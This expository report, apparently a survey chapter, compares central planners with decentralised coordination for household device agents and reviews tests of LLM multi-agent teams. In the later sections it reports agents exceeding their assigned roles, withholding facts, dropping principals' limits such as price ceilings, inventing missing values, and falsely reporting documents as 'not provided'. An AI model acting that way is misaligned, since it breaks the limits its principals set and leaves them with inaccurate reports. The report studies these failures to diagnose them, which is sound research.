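These runs show sensible behaviour, but they cover only one request. Every retry went to the same machine, and the planner never failed. In a flat with a single window motor, retrying and reporting the failure may be all a planner can do. An early report would at least give the person time to open the window by hand.

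Success on computers may not carry over to appliances. Li and colleagues tested five systems on DevicesWorld, which includes simulated appliances whose condition an agent learns only by querying them. The best system completed 12.5% of tasks.

### One planner and three appliances

El Makroum and colleagues tested a central planner for household appliances in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*. The planner and its three appliance agents produced schedules in simulation, without running real appliances.

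The aim was to use electricity when it was cheapest. The researchers divided the day into 96 quarter-hours and used real Austrian prices. If Cₜ is the price in quarter-hour t and an appliance needs d quarter-hours, its agent looks for the starting time t that minimises

Cₜ + Cₜ₊₁ + … + Cₜ₊d₋₁.

The washing machine needs 8 quarter-hours, the dishwasher 6 and the car 24. A calculator tool adds up the prices, so each agent only has to call it and recommend a start. The orchestrator fetches the prices, calls the agents one at a time and enters their recommendations in the schedule. Three models each attempted the job five times:

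| Model | Scheduled the washing machine alone | Scheduled all three appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In four of its five attempts at the larger job, GPT-OSS scheduled the washing machine and never called the other two agents. Qwen's one complete schedule didn't give the car the cheapest slot. The orchestrator's prompt listed the steps in order and included the instruction "Do not skip any appliance", so these models failed to finish a procedure they had been given. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS was the largest of the three.

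Llama used 13,122 tokens, the units of text that language models process, to schedule one appliance. The four steps were getting the prices, calling the agent, entering the schedule and finishing. Scheduling three appliances took 32,883 tokens and nine steps, including a calendar check for the car's deadline. The time rose from 4.8 to 14.7 seconds on unusually fast hardware that handled about 2,500 tokens a second. El Makroum and colleagues estimate that ordinary services, at 50 to 150 tokens a second, would take 4 to 12 minutes. That may be too pessimistic, because the token count includes input text, which models process much faster than they generate output.

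The models also needed help finding the day's most expensive three hours. None used the price calculator until the prompt mentioned it, and all three answered correctly only after the prompt explained the procedure.

The experiment did not test the main advantage of a central planner, which is that it can schedule all the appliances together. Each appliance had a separate scheduling problem, with no limit on their combined power. In the reference solution, the car starts charging at 00:15, the washing machine starts at 02:30 and the dishwasher at 02:45. All three then run together for an hour and a half and draw 11.2 kilowatts. On the flat's 3.5-kilowatt circuit, the washing machine and dishwasher alone would cut the power, even though each has the cheapest possible slot. An orchestrator has to check the combined schedule as well as collect the recommendations.

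The calendar didn't create a conflict either, because the cheapest time to charge the car was already before its deadline. All the runs used one household and one day's prices.

### The case for and against central planning

A central planner interprets the request once, so the window motor and the heater can't act on different readings of "ready". It can also consider all the tasks together, and so run the washing machine before the heater. It leaves a single record to inspect when something goes wrong. UFO³, for example, logs the planner's reasoning, the commands, and the graph before and after each edit. If the study is cold at nine, the person can check whether the graph lacked an arrow or the window motor failed.

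Central checking also appears to limit the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of computer tasks, with the same computing budget for each. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nothing checked their results, compared with 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked them.

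Whether a team did better than one agent depended on the task. Centrally coordinated teams did 80.8% better than a single agent in financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when one agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. None of these tasks involved household devices. In the flat, vacuuming and airing can happen separately, but the window must then be closed before the heating starts. For a short, ordered job like this, one agent commanding all the devices directly may work better than an orchestrator with several device agents.

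A system with one planner can also stop entirely when that planner fails. In UFO³, if the planner's machine disconnects, the device agents abort its tasks. This keeps forgotten jobs from running on a server, but in a flat it could leave the window open in January. A backup planner could take over, but it would need an up-to-date copy of the plan. A simpler precaution is to give each device a task that ends safely without further instructions, such as "open now, and close at eight unless told otherwise".

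If the planner misreads the request, the error affects every device. For example, if it misreads the time of the call as nine in the evening, the window, vacuum and heater all follow the wrong schedule. Devices that interpreted the request separately might disagree, which could expose the mistake, but only if something compared their interpretations. Once the person knows about a central error, it is easier to fix because one correction changes all the tasks. The planner can help the person catch it early by showing its plan before any device acts.

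The planner may also lack information about conditions around each device. The registry can show that the window opens fully but not that someone put a plant on the sill this morning. UFO³ partly addresses this problem by describing tasks in ordinary language and letting device agents choose the method. Device agents can also report obstacles, and the planner can then edit the graph. This works only if a sensor detects the plant and the device agent reports it.

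Planning also takes time. UFO³ took 16 to 20 seconds to create a graph and 8 to 12 seconds for each round of edits. That is fast enough when the room has to be ready in two hours, but too slow for "stop the vacuum, they're calling early". Simple commands should bypass the planner. *Raven* allows this by having its planner first decide whether a request needs a graph. Safety cut-outs should work on the device, without waiting for any planner.

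Central planning also brings together private information that would otherwise stay on separate devices, such as calendar events and when someone is at home. The models that El Makroum and colleagues tested ran on an outside company's servers. Their orchestrator used only the title and time of each calendar event, but a title such as "oncology follow-up" is revealing. In the flat, the phone could send only "call at nine" instead of the event's title. Running the planner at home would keep the rest of the information there. But home hardware may only support a smaller or slower model, and two of the three models in their test couldn't reliably schedule three appliances even on fast servers.

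## Dividing work without a central planner

Device agents can also divide the work among themselves without relying on one planner. Each agent then acts on its own readings and on what the others send.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in the 1950s, when they developed *team theory*. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. A phone, a window motor and a heater that serve one person fit this definition. Their designers don't need to give them incentives to cooperate, but Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that a team's ability to pass information is still limited, and that passing it uses resources.

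Suppose the motor opened the window at seven and can close it at 7:30 or at 8:00. If the call is at nine, a full hour of fresh air is worth 10. Half an hour is worth 6 whenever the call takes place. There is a 20% chance that the call moves to 8:30, and then closing the window at 8:00 leaves the room too cold, which is worth 0. A motor that hears nothing from the phone does best by always closing at 8:00:

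0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If the phone reports the time of the call before 7:30, the motor can choose the better closing time in each case:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

The message is therefore worth 1.2, and the phone should send it if the combined penalty for delay, battery use and lost privacy is less than 1.2. Team theory studies which information each member should have and how each should act on it. In this small case, a few sums are enough to work out both. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, used an example to show how a standard optimisation method can find the best rules for some larger teams. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, simple linear rules are optimal when the uncertainties follow bell curves and the penalties are quadratic, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves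 every case efficiently.

In these problems each member decides once. Household devices decide again and again, and each action changes what they sense next. The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, covers this situation. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) lists seven parts:

| Part | In the flat |
|---|---|
| Agents | Phone, window motor, heater |
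| States | The temperature, the window's position, the time of the call |
| Actions for each agent | Heat or stay off, open or close |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the current state and all the agents' actions |
| Rewards | How good the state and the actions are for the person |
| Observations for each agent | A thermometer reading, a calendar entry |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each set of readings is after the agents act |

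Each agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on its own readings so far. The task is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this problem is *NEXP-complete* with two or more agents and a fixed number of steps. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. (The 2013 date is for an online reissue. Researchers usually cite the 2002 journal version, written with Robert Givan.)

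The number of possible policies grows doubly exponentially with time. If the heater gets a reading of cold or warm every quarter of an hour and then switches on or off, it can face 14 histories of readings over three quarter-hours, which allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, policies. Over the two hours from seven to nine, it can face 510 histories, which allows 2⁵¹⁰ policies, a number with 154 digits. Each extra quarter-hour roughly squares the total.

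A single program that receives all the readings has just as many policies to choose from, but it can replace the history of readings with a list of possible states and their probabilities, and use that list to find the best action. Two separate devices can't do this independently, because the heater's best action after "cold, cold, warm" depends on what the window motor is doing, which depends on readings that the heater never receives. The designer therefore has to choose the two complete policies together.

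The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiled floor with rules about which tiles can be adjacent. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position on the floor and name a tile for it. They lose a point if their two tiles couldn't belong to the same correctly tiled floor. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same correct plan for the entire floor. Finding policies that never lose a point is therefore as hard as tiling the floor, and the floor can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

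This result is about the best possible policies in the worst case, and the devices in a flat need neither. It also assumes that the devices can't share everything they sense. If every device received every reading immediately, the problem would become the easier one of controlling them all with a single program. Home networks can come close to that, except when messages arrive late or appliances of different makes can't read one another's data.

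A Dec-POMDP also does not specify who works out the policies. Bernstein and colleagues assume that a planner works them out in advance and the agents then act separately. Critch and Krueger contrast this with agents that also learn separately, and find no single method that works well everywhere. Appliances from different makers rarely train together, so a practical system needs a procedure they can follow once installed in the flat.

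### Bidding for a job

The best-known procedure of this kind is the *contract net*, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. An agent with a job to assign, called the manager, announces the job, and agents that could do it reply with bids. The manager awards the job to the best bidder, which carries it out and reports the result. No agent is permanently in charge, because the manager of one job can bid on the next.

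Suppose the phone holds the calendar and needs a device to remind the person at 8:50 that the call is in ten minutes. The exchange could run as follows:

1. **Announce.** The phone describes the job and asks every device with a speaker or a screen to bid by 8:45.
2. **Bid.** The smart speaker in the kitchen bids 0.8, the laptop in the study 0.5 and the washing machine, which has a buzzer, 40.
3. **Award.** The phone picks the highest number, so the washing machine gets the job.
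4. **Report.** At 8:50 the washing machine buzzes behind the bathroom door and reports that it has given the reminder.

A person making coffee next to the smart speaker misses a call because the washing machine won the bidding to announce it. The speaker and the laptop bid on a scale from 0 to 1, but the washing machine's maker used a scale from 0 to 100, so its bid of 40 beat theirs. On a common scale, its bid would have been 0.4, the lowest of the three.

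A range check would catch that mistake, but not bids that fall within the same range and measure different things. The speaker's 0.8 might be the probability that the person hears the reminder, while the laptop's 0.95 might be the probability that it can display a notification. The laptop would then win and show the notification in an empty study. To prevent this, the announcement has to define the bid, for example as the probability that the person responds within a minute. The phone can also compare bids with results. If the laptop has bid 0.95 for 20 reminders and the person responded to 8 of them, the phone should treat the laptop's next bid of 0.95 as roughly 0.4.

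Even accurate bids can lead to a poor division of work when the manager hands out jobs one at a time. Suppose the phone also needs a device to listen for a delivery at 8:50, and each device can do only one job at once. The speaker has a 0.8 probability of succeeding at the reminder and 0.9 at the delivery. The laptop has a 0.5 probability of succeeding at the reminder and 0.1 at the delivery. If the phone announces the reminder first, the speaker wins it and the laptop has to listen for the delivery, for a total of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 expected successes. Giving the reminder to the laptop and the delivery to the speaker would raise the total to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

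How serious this is depends on the kind of job. Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić (2004) classified task allocation problems among robots by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the system assigns only the current tasks or also plans ahead. The reminder and the delivery belong to the easiest class, in which each device does one task, each task needs one device, and the system doesn't plan ahead. Standard algorithms quickly find the best assignment if they consider both jobs together. Getting the room ready is harder and less suited to bidding, because it needs the window motor and the heater in the right order, and neither can bid for a fresh, warm room on its own. Finding the best schedule for jobs of this sort is NP-hard in general.

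### Agreeing on a schedule

When the devices' choices affect one another, they can treat the schedule as a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*, or DCOP. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define a DCOP by its agents, its variables, a finite *domain* of possible values for each variable, a set of cost functions, and a rule that assigns each variable to an agent. The goal is to choose values that minimise the total cost. Each agent has access only to the cost functions that involve its own variables and communicates only with its *neighbours*, the agents that share a cost function with it. In the flat, the washing machine wouldn't need information about why heating early is expensive.

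The heater and the washing machine must each run in either an early or a late slot before nine. Running early has a penalty of 3 for the heater, because the room cools down again, and 1 for the washing machine, because the laundry sits wet for longer. Running both in the same slot has a penalty of 10, because it trips the circuit.

| Heater | Washing machine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | 10 |
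| Early | Early | 3 + 1 + 10 = 14 |
| Early | Late | 3 |
| Late | Early | 1 |

Suppose both agents start in the late slot. Each calculates that it could avoid the cost of 10 by moving to the early slot. If both move at once, they share the early slot and the total rises to 14. Each then calculates that it should move back, and the total returns to 10. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they keep switching indefinitely, even though both have calculated correctly.

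The *maximum gain message* (MGM) rule prevents this with one more message. Before anyone moves, each agent works out how much it could save by moving alone and sends that number to its neighbours. Only the agent with the largest saving moves. The heater would save 10 − 3 = 7 and the washing machine 10 − 1 = 9, so the washing machine moves. The total falls to 1, the lowest possible. If the savings were equal, the agents would need a tie-break, such as the lower serial number. The messages are short, and because neighbours never move at the same time, the total never rises. If something interrupts the process, the appliances can use the schedule they have reached.

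MGM stops when no agent can reduce the total cost by moving alone, even if a better schedule exists. Suppose the heater starts in the early slot and the washing machine in the late one, for a total of 3. Moving only the heater would raise the total to 10, and moving only the washing machine would raise it to 14, so both stay where they are, although swapping slots would reduce the total to 1. MGM begins from random values, and the other three possible starts in this example all lead to 1. The loss would be larger if heating early cost 9 instead of 3, because the total would then stay at 9 while the best schedule still totaled 1. Fioretto and colleagues note that MGM gives no guarantee about the quality of its result.

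A schedule is *k-optimal* if no group of up to k agents can improve it by changing their values together. The schedule that costs 3 is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. In team problems with smooth, bowl-shaped costs, a plan that no member can improve alone is also the best plan for the team. Appliance scheduling doesn't have costs of that shape, because the two appliances either share a slot or don't.

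Agents can also break the symmetry with randomness. In the simplest version, an agent that could save by moving does so with probability one half and otherwise waits. Starting from the shared late slot, the two appliances separate after two rounds on average, but they are as likely to end at 3 as at 1 because neither agent checks which of them would save more. The *distributed stochastic algorithm* in the survey by Fioretto and colleagues also lets agents choose values with smaller gains, which helps them escape such dead ends, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the solution either.

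Agents that need the best schedule can use a complete algorithm such as DPOP, in which they pass tables of costs along a chain or a tree. The washing machine works out its best reply to each of the heater's choices. If the heater runs early, the washing machine runs late at a cost of 0, and if the heater runs late, it runs early at a cost of 1. It sends those two costs to the heater, which adds its own costs of 3 for running early and 0 for running late. The totals are 3 and 1, so the heater chooses the late slot and reports its choice back, and the washing machine takes the early slot. This takes two messages, whichever slots the appliances started in.

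DPOP's weakness is the size of its tables. If six appliances share one circuit, the first table has to cover every combination of slots for the other five. That is 2⁵ = 32 entries with two slots each, but 96⁵, or about 8 billion, if the slots are the 96 quarter-hours of a day. Other complete algorithms need little memory but can require an exponential number of messages. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even for a central planner.

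Some algorithms let one agent act as a temporary central planner for part of the problem. In OptAPO, when neighbouring agents find that their choices conflict, the one with the highest priority collects the others' options and the penalty attached to each, solves that part of the problem and proposes new choices. Fioretto and colleagues report that OptAPO outperformed many fully distributed search methods but revealed more of each agent's information. This disclosure may matter little when all the appliances belong to one person.

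### From neighbouring homes to single appliances

*A Realistic Dataset for the Smart Home Device Scheduling Problem for DCOPs* (Kluegel, Iqbal and colleagues, 2017) presents a benchmark for scheduling heaters, washing machines, robot vacuums and other devices across a neighbourhood. Each device has one variable for each time step, and the variable's possible values are the actions the device can take. A vacuum can run, charge or stop. The residents' rules, such as a living room that is at least 75% clean by six in the evening, are hard constraints, so any schedule that breaks one is ruled out. To check the rules, the system predicts how each action will change the temperature, the cleanliness of the floor, the vacuum's battery charge and similar conditions. Among the schedules that satisfy the rules, the agents look for one with a low electricity bill and low peak demand.

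In this benchmark, each agent acts as a central planner for a whole home, controlling all its devices and checking the residents' rules internally. Only the costs of several homes' combined peak demand connect the agents. These costs depend on each home's total consumption, not on what each appliance is doing.

If each appliance is an agent, the agents have to coordinate to solve some problems that one program used to solve internally. The washing machine can still handle the price of electricity for a wash on its own, but the rule that the study must be warm by nine involves both the heater and the window motor, because both affect the room's temperature. They have to exchange plans, and at least one of them needs a model of how fast an open window cools the room.

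The circuit limit also becomes a constraint between agents, sometimes more than two. Three appliances that each draw 1.5 kilowatts can run in any pair on a 3.5-kilowatt circuit, but all three together would trip it. Pairwise rules can prevent this only by also forbidding a harmless pair. Kluegel and colleagues point out that tests of DCOP algorithms often assume pairwise constraints and one variable per agent, and that both assumptions are often unrealistic. The second assumption can hold for an appliance with one continuous job, if it chooses only its starting time. For example, an hour-long wash between seven and nine has five possible starts on the quarter-hour.

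The standard DCOP model also assumes that nothing changes while the agents work out a schedule. If the call moves to 8:30 before they finish, some agents may still be using the old deadline, and all of them have to start again with the new one.

### Tests with language-model agents

The algorithms above exchange numbers under fixed rules. Language-model agents can also exchange explanations and proposals, which might help when nobody has written down the costs. Recent tests partly address whether it does.

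Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, a workshop paper of July 2026, divided a logic puzzle among three agents. The puzzle asks which person, colour, pet and drink belong to each of four houses. One agent had the clues that link two facts about the same house, another had the clues about which houses are next to each other, and the third had the clues that rule things out. No agent could solve the puzzle alone. They couldn't talk to one another either. In each round, a language model acting as planner looked at the shared list of remaining possibilities and decided which agent to ask about which entry. The researchers ran the same planner with language-model agents, under two styles of prompt, and with conventional logic programs:

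| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Steps within the agent's role | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, ordinary prompts | 48 | 13 | 89% | Yes |
| Language models, logic-style prompts | 40 | 14 | 81% | Yes |
| Logic programs | 31 | 5 | 100% | No |

The logic programs made no mistakes, but the planner kept sending them similar questions after the answers had stopped adding information. Osama and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and it also occurred with two modified versions of the logic programs. They attribute it to the planner, and the puzzle's structure supports that explanation. Each step of the solution follows from one agent's clues and the rule that no value appears twice, so a simple loop that put every open question to each agent in turn should have solved the puzzle, provided the programs applied that rule.

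The language-model agents finished partly by overstepping their roles and ruling out possibilities that their own clues didn't justify. The checker flagged 4 such eliminations under ordinary prompts and 12 under logic-style prompts, though it also flagged harmless removals of possibilities that were already gone. The agents still reached the right answer in this puzzle. In a flat, a heater agent might similarly assume the window is closed without any report from the motor, and it would be wrong whenever the window was open.

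The main comparison uses single runs of one small puzzle. Osama and colleagues report that the planner and the logic programs reached a fully correct solution after the team added a check on the planner's steps, a review of its plans and more structured prompts. The study shows that a central planner can fail to combine correct local knowledge, but not that the agents would have done better by negotiating.

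*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, May 2026) includes agents that respond to one another. It compares how well five arrangements of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. All five had the same tools, basic prompt and limit on reply length, and none could search the web. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

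| Arrangement | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: three agents work in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble: three agents answer separately and a program combines the answers | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator: a planner divides the question among specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate: agents read and criticise one another's answers | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus: agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

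The market price scored 0.152, slightly better than all five arrangements. None of the ten pairwise differences between the arrangements was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a difference as small as the one between the orchestrator and the debate would take roughly 2,000 to 2,500 questions.

Discussion between agents can make their forecasts worse. When asked whether the price of oil would reach a certain level, the agents that worked separately gave a combined probability of 58% and the orchestrator gave 55%, while the debate ended at 12% and the consensus at 15%. The price did reach that level. On a question about an acting nomination, the consensus agents lowered their estimate to 35% through discussion, while the other four arrangements gave between 83% and 87%. The nomination went ahead. Nechepurenko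 and Shuvalov picked these cases because the arrangements disagreed so strongly, so the cases don't show how common this failure is.

Neither study found that peer negotiation beats central control at equal cost. Osama and colleagues tested no negotiating agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did not hold total cost equal, and their orchestrator scored slightly better than the debate but cost about a third more. Only their ensemble and consensus methods cost the same. The ensemble, whose agents don't communicate, did better, but it has no central planner, so this result does not test central control. Kim and colleagues compared agent teams with equal computing budgets and found that the better kind of team depended on the task.

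The forecasting test also leaves out the main reason for devices to communicate, which is that each has information the others lack. All the agents in the test were copies of one model with access to the same facts, so they had little to exchange except opinions. In the flat, only the phone has the new time of the call, and only the window motor can detect that the window is jammed. Sharing such facts is more useful than another round of debate.

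## How the meaning of a request is lost between devices

A fact that only the phone has, such as the new time of a call, helps the other devices only if it reaches them intact. When an orchestrator directs device agents, a request such as "I have a call at nine and the flat is stuffy, get it ready" changes form several times before reaching a motor. The smart speaker turns sound into text, the orchestrator turns the text into a goal and the goal into sub-goals, and each device agent turns its sub-goal into commands. Each step is a *handover*, in which one program passes on its own version of the request and the next works from that version.

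Suppose the orchestrator understands the request perfectly. The person has a video call at nine, and by 8:50 the study should be aired, clean, quiet and at 20 degrees. The orchestrator then writes a short sub-goal for each device. Each row below is a different morning on which the messages leave one thing out and everything else goes well:

| What is missing | Sub-goal | What the device does | Result at nine |
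|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | Vacuum: "Clean as much of the study as one charge allows" | Cleans half the floor before its battery runs out | The dirty half is the one the camera shows |
| A constraint | Washing machine: "Wash last night's load this morning" | Starts at 8:50, when the heater has finished | The machine is running during the call |
| An exact value | Heater: "Warm the study before nine" | Heats to its default of 17 degrees | The room is too cold |
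| Who is responsible | Window: "Open at seven". Heater: "Start once the window is shut" | The window opens and the heater waits | The window is still open and the room is cold |

Every device met its sub-goal, so every agent can accurately report success. The messages also look complete. Nothing in "Warm the study before nine" shows that the orchestrator left out a target temperature, so the heater's agent has no particular reason to ask for one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test in which models that lacked a required value tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. If the heater's agent invents a target of 17 degrees, the omission stays hidden until someone sits down in the room.

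*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several language-model agents, lists four types of handover error from earlier work: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The table shows data gaps. In the flat, referential drift might mean that "it" changes from the study to the living room, signal corruption that 8:50 arrives as 8:05, and a capability gap that a request to close the window goes to a motor that can only open it.

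The orchestrator could attach the person's original sentence to every sub-goal. This would restore the reason and the deadline, though not the 20 degrees, which the person never mentioned. Each device agent would also have to interpret the sentence again, and they might interpret it differently.

### One interpreter or six

If any program interpreting a request gets it right with probability 0.95, then six devices that interpret it separately and make mistakes independently will all get it right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If one program interprets the request for all six, that probability is 0.95.

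| | Six interpreters | One interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| All six devices right | 73.5% | 95% |
| Exactly one device wrong | 23.2% | 0% |
| All six devices wrong | 1 in 64 million | 5% |
| Average number of wrong devices | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both designs misdirect the same number of devices on average, but they group the mistakes differently. When one of six interpreters fails, usually only its own device is wrong and conflicts with the other five, whereas a mistake by a single shared interpreter misdirects all six devices without any conflict between them.

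Suppose the devices use disagreement to catch mistakes: each of the six programs interprets the whole request, and the devices act on a reading only if at least four programs share it. If the programs make mistakes independently, at least four are right 99.8% of the time, which is better than either design in the table.

That figure depends heavily on the interpreters making mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a flat where several devices run the same model and all hear the same ambiguous sentence. Suppose each interpreter is still right 95% of the time, but 3% of requests mislead all six at once and their other mistakes are independent. All six are then right about 86% of the time, but the majority is right only 97% of the time. Shared mistakes make the interpreters agree more often, but also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. In general, the probability that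 all six are right ranges from 70%, if no two ever err on the same request, to 95%, if they always err together.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates between language models that ended in a wrong answer. Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to recover from an error. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents using the same model coordinate easily but tend to miss the same errors.

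The single interpreter's 95% also assumes perfect handovers. If each of the six sub-goals has a 0.98 probability of reaching its device with all the information the device needs, the whole job is conveyed correctly with probability 0.95 × 0.98⁶, or about 0.84. If the probability per handover is below about 0.96, the single interpreter does no better than six independent ones that each hear the person directly.

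### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected the full records, or *traces*, of runs from seven systems in which language-model agents work as a team. Expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and grouped the failures they found. Three of them then labelled traces separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers checked a language model against the human labels, then used it to annotate the rest of the 1,642 traces.

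The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, with fourteen failure modes in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often a run fails:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Repeating completed steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing earlier conversation (2.8%); disobeying the agent's assigned role (1.5%) |
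| Misalignment between agents, 32.35% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the task, 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Most of these agents worked in software teams, in roles such as programmer and tester, while others solved maths problems or operated apps. Failures that arise in long conversations, such as restarting the discussion, matter less for a heater that receives one sub-goal. Devices can still drop a requirement, fail to ask for clarification, withhold a fact or stop too early. They can also act against their own reasoning, as when an agent works out that the window must close before heating but starts the heater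 anyway.

In one case that resembles a household setting, a supervising agent gave a phone agent an email address as the login name for an app. The phone agent found in the app's documentation that the login name had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the logins failed.

Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input make up less than 3% of the failures, but the share could well be higher among devices in a flat. Software agents often receive whole documents or conversations, whereas a device may receive only a single line. The figure may also miss some cases, because an annotator can spot a withheld fact only if the trace shows that some agent had it.

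Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a simulated software company, without changing its model. More precise role descriptions raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. A redesigned workflow, which checked the work against the overall objective before finishing, raised it by 15.6 points. On the morning with the open window, a similar check of the room would have found that it was cold and the window was open, although neither agent had a fault to report.

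Agents can be misaligned without one misjudging what another knew. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn MAST's misalignment cases into a test of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and intend. They set aside most of the maths traces because the second agent in those only executed code. Of the 242 other traces they coded, 39 contained a clear question about a partner's knowledge and enough evidence to answer it.

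In one of those cases, a supervisor sent a password to an agent that needed an access token. In another, a programming agent entered a time in hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23, and the tester checked the schedule but not the format. Similarly, a window motor that accepts only whole hours could reject "08:30" or read it as 8:00.

Ishfaq and Melo trained a small model on the 39 cases, but the settings were so cautious that the model barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training helps. They also cite research in which leading models could correctly report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on hard tasks that required acting on them. Likewise, an orchestrator might answer, if asked, that the washing machine has no information about the call, and still omit the call from its message.

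### Agents that neither ask nor check

MAST covers agents with a common task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and tools and acted for a different party. Some of the failures, such as a buyer's agent revealing its spending limit to the seller, don't arise when every device serves the same person. But in four of the eight groups of scenarios, including legal work and customer records, the agents' interests were aligned. Those agents were like a phone and a heater that serve one person but can't read each other's data.

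Whether an agent contacted another depended mainly on how its task was worded. If the task named the agent that held a missing document, the first agent usually sent it a message. Otherwise, it often worked without the document, even though it could look up which agents were available. Some lead agents then reported that a document was "not provided" when they had never contacted the agent that had it. A household orchestrator may therefore need to provide more than a list of devices. The heater's sub-goal should state that the phone has the time of the call.

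When delegating tasks, models also frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. The same kind of loss occurs when "quiet by nine" is dropped from a request to run a wash. These failures occurred with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. Other agents accepted false reports like this and stopped trying. In the flat, no device would challenge a false "window shut" report from the motor to the heater, even if a thermometer in the study showed the temperature falling. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labelling and make claims about which failures occur,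 not how often.

Pitre and colleagues studied agents that all discussed the same question and had no separate principals. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models and built their taxonomy of failures from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and there were failures in reaching or judging consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly because the sample excludes debates in which the agents corrected their error and reached the right answer.

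Of the 500 successful debates compared with the failed ones, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining facts. These percentages don't apply to household devices, which divide a job instead of debating one answer, but extra evidence would probably still help them more than extra discussion.

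### When a missing fact makes success impossible

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when better reasoning can't replace a missing fact. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) what an agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it. For any observation y, several states may look the same to the agent. A rule that always selects a valid action exists if and only if, for every y, all the states that produce y have at least one valid action in common:

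⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y.

An agent following a fixed rule takes the same action in all states that look the same to it, so the rule works only if that action is valid in every one of them. If each group of states that look the same to the agent shares a valid action, the rule can pick that action.

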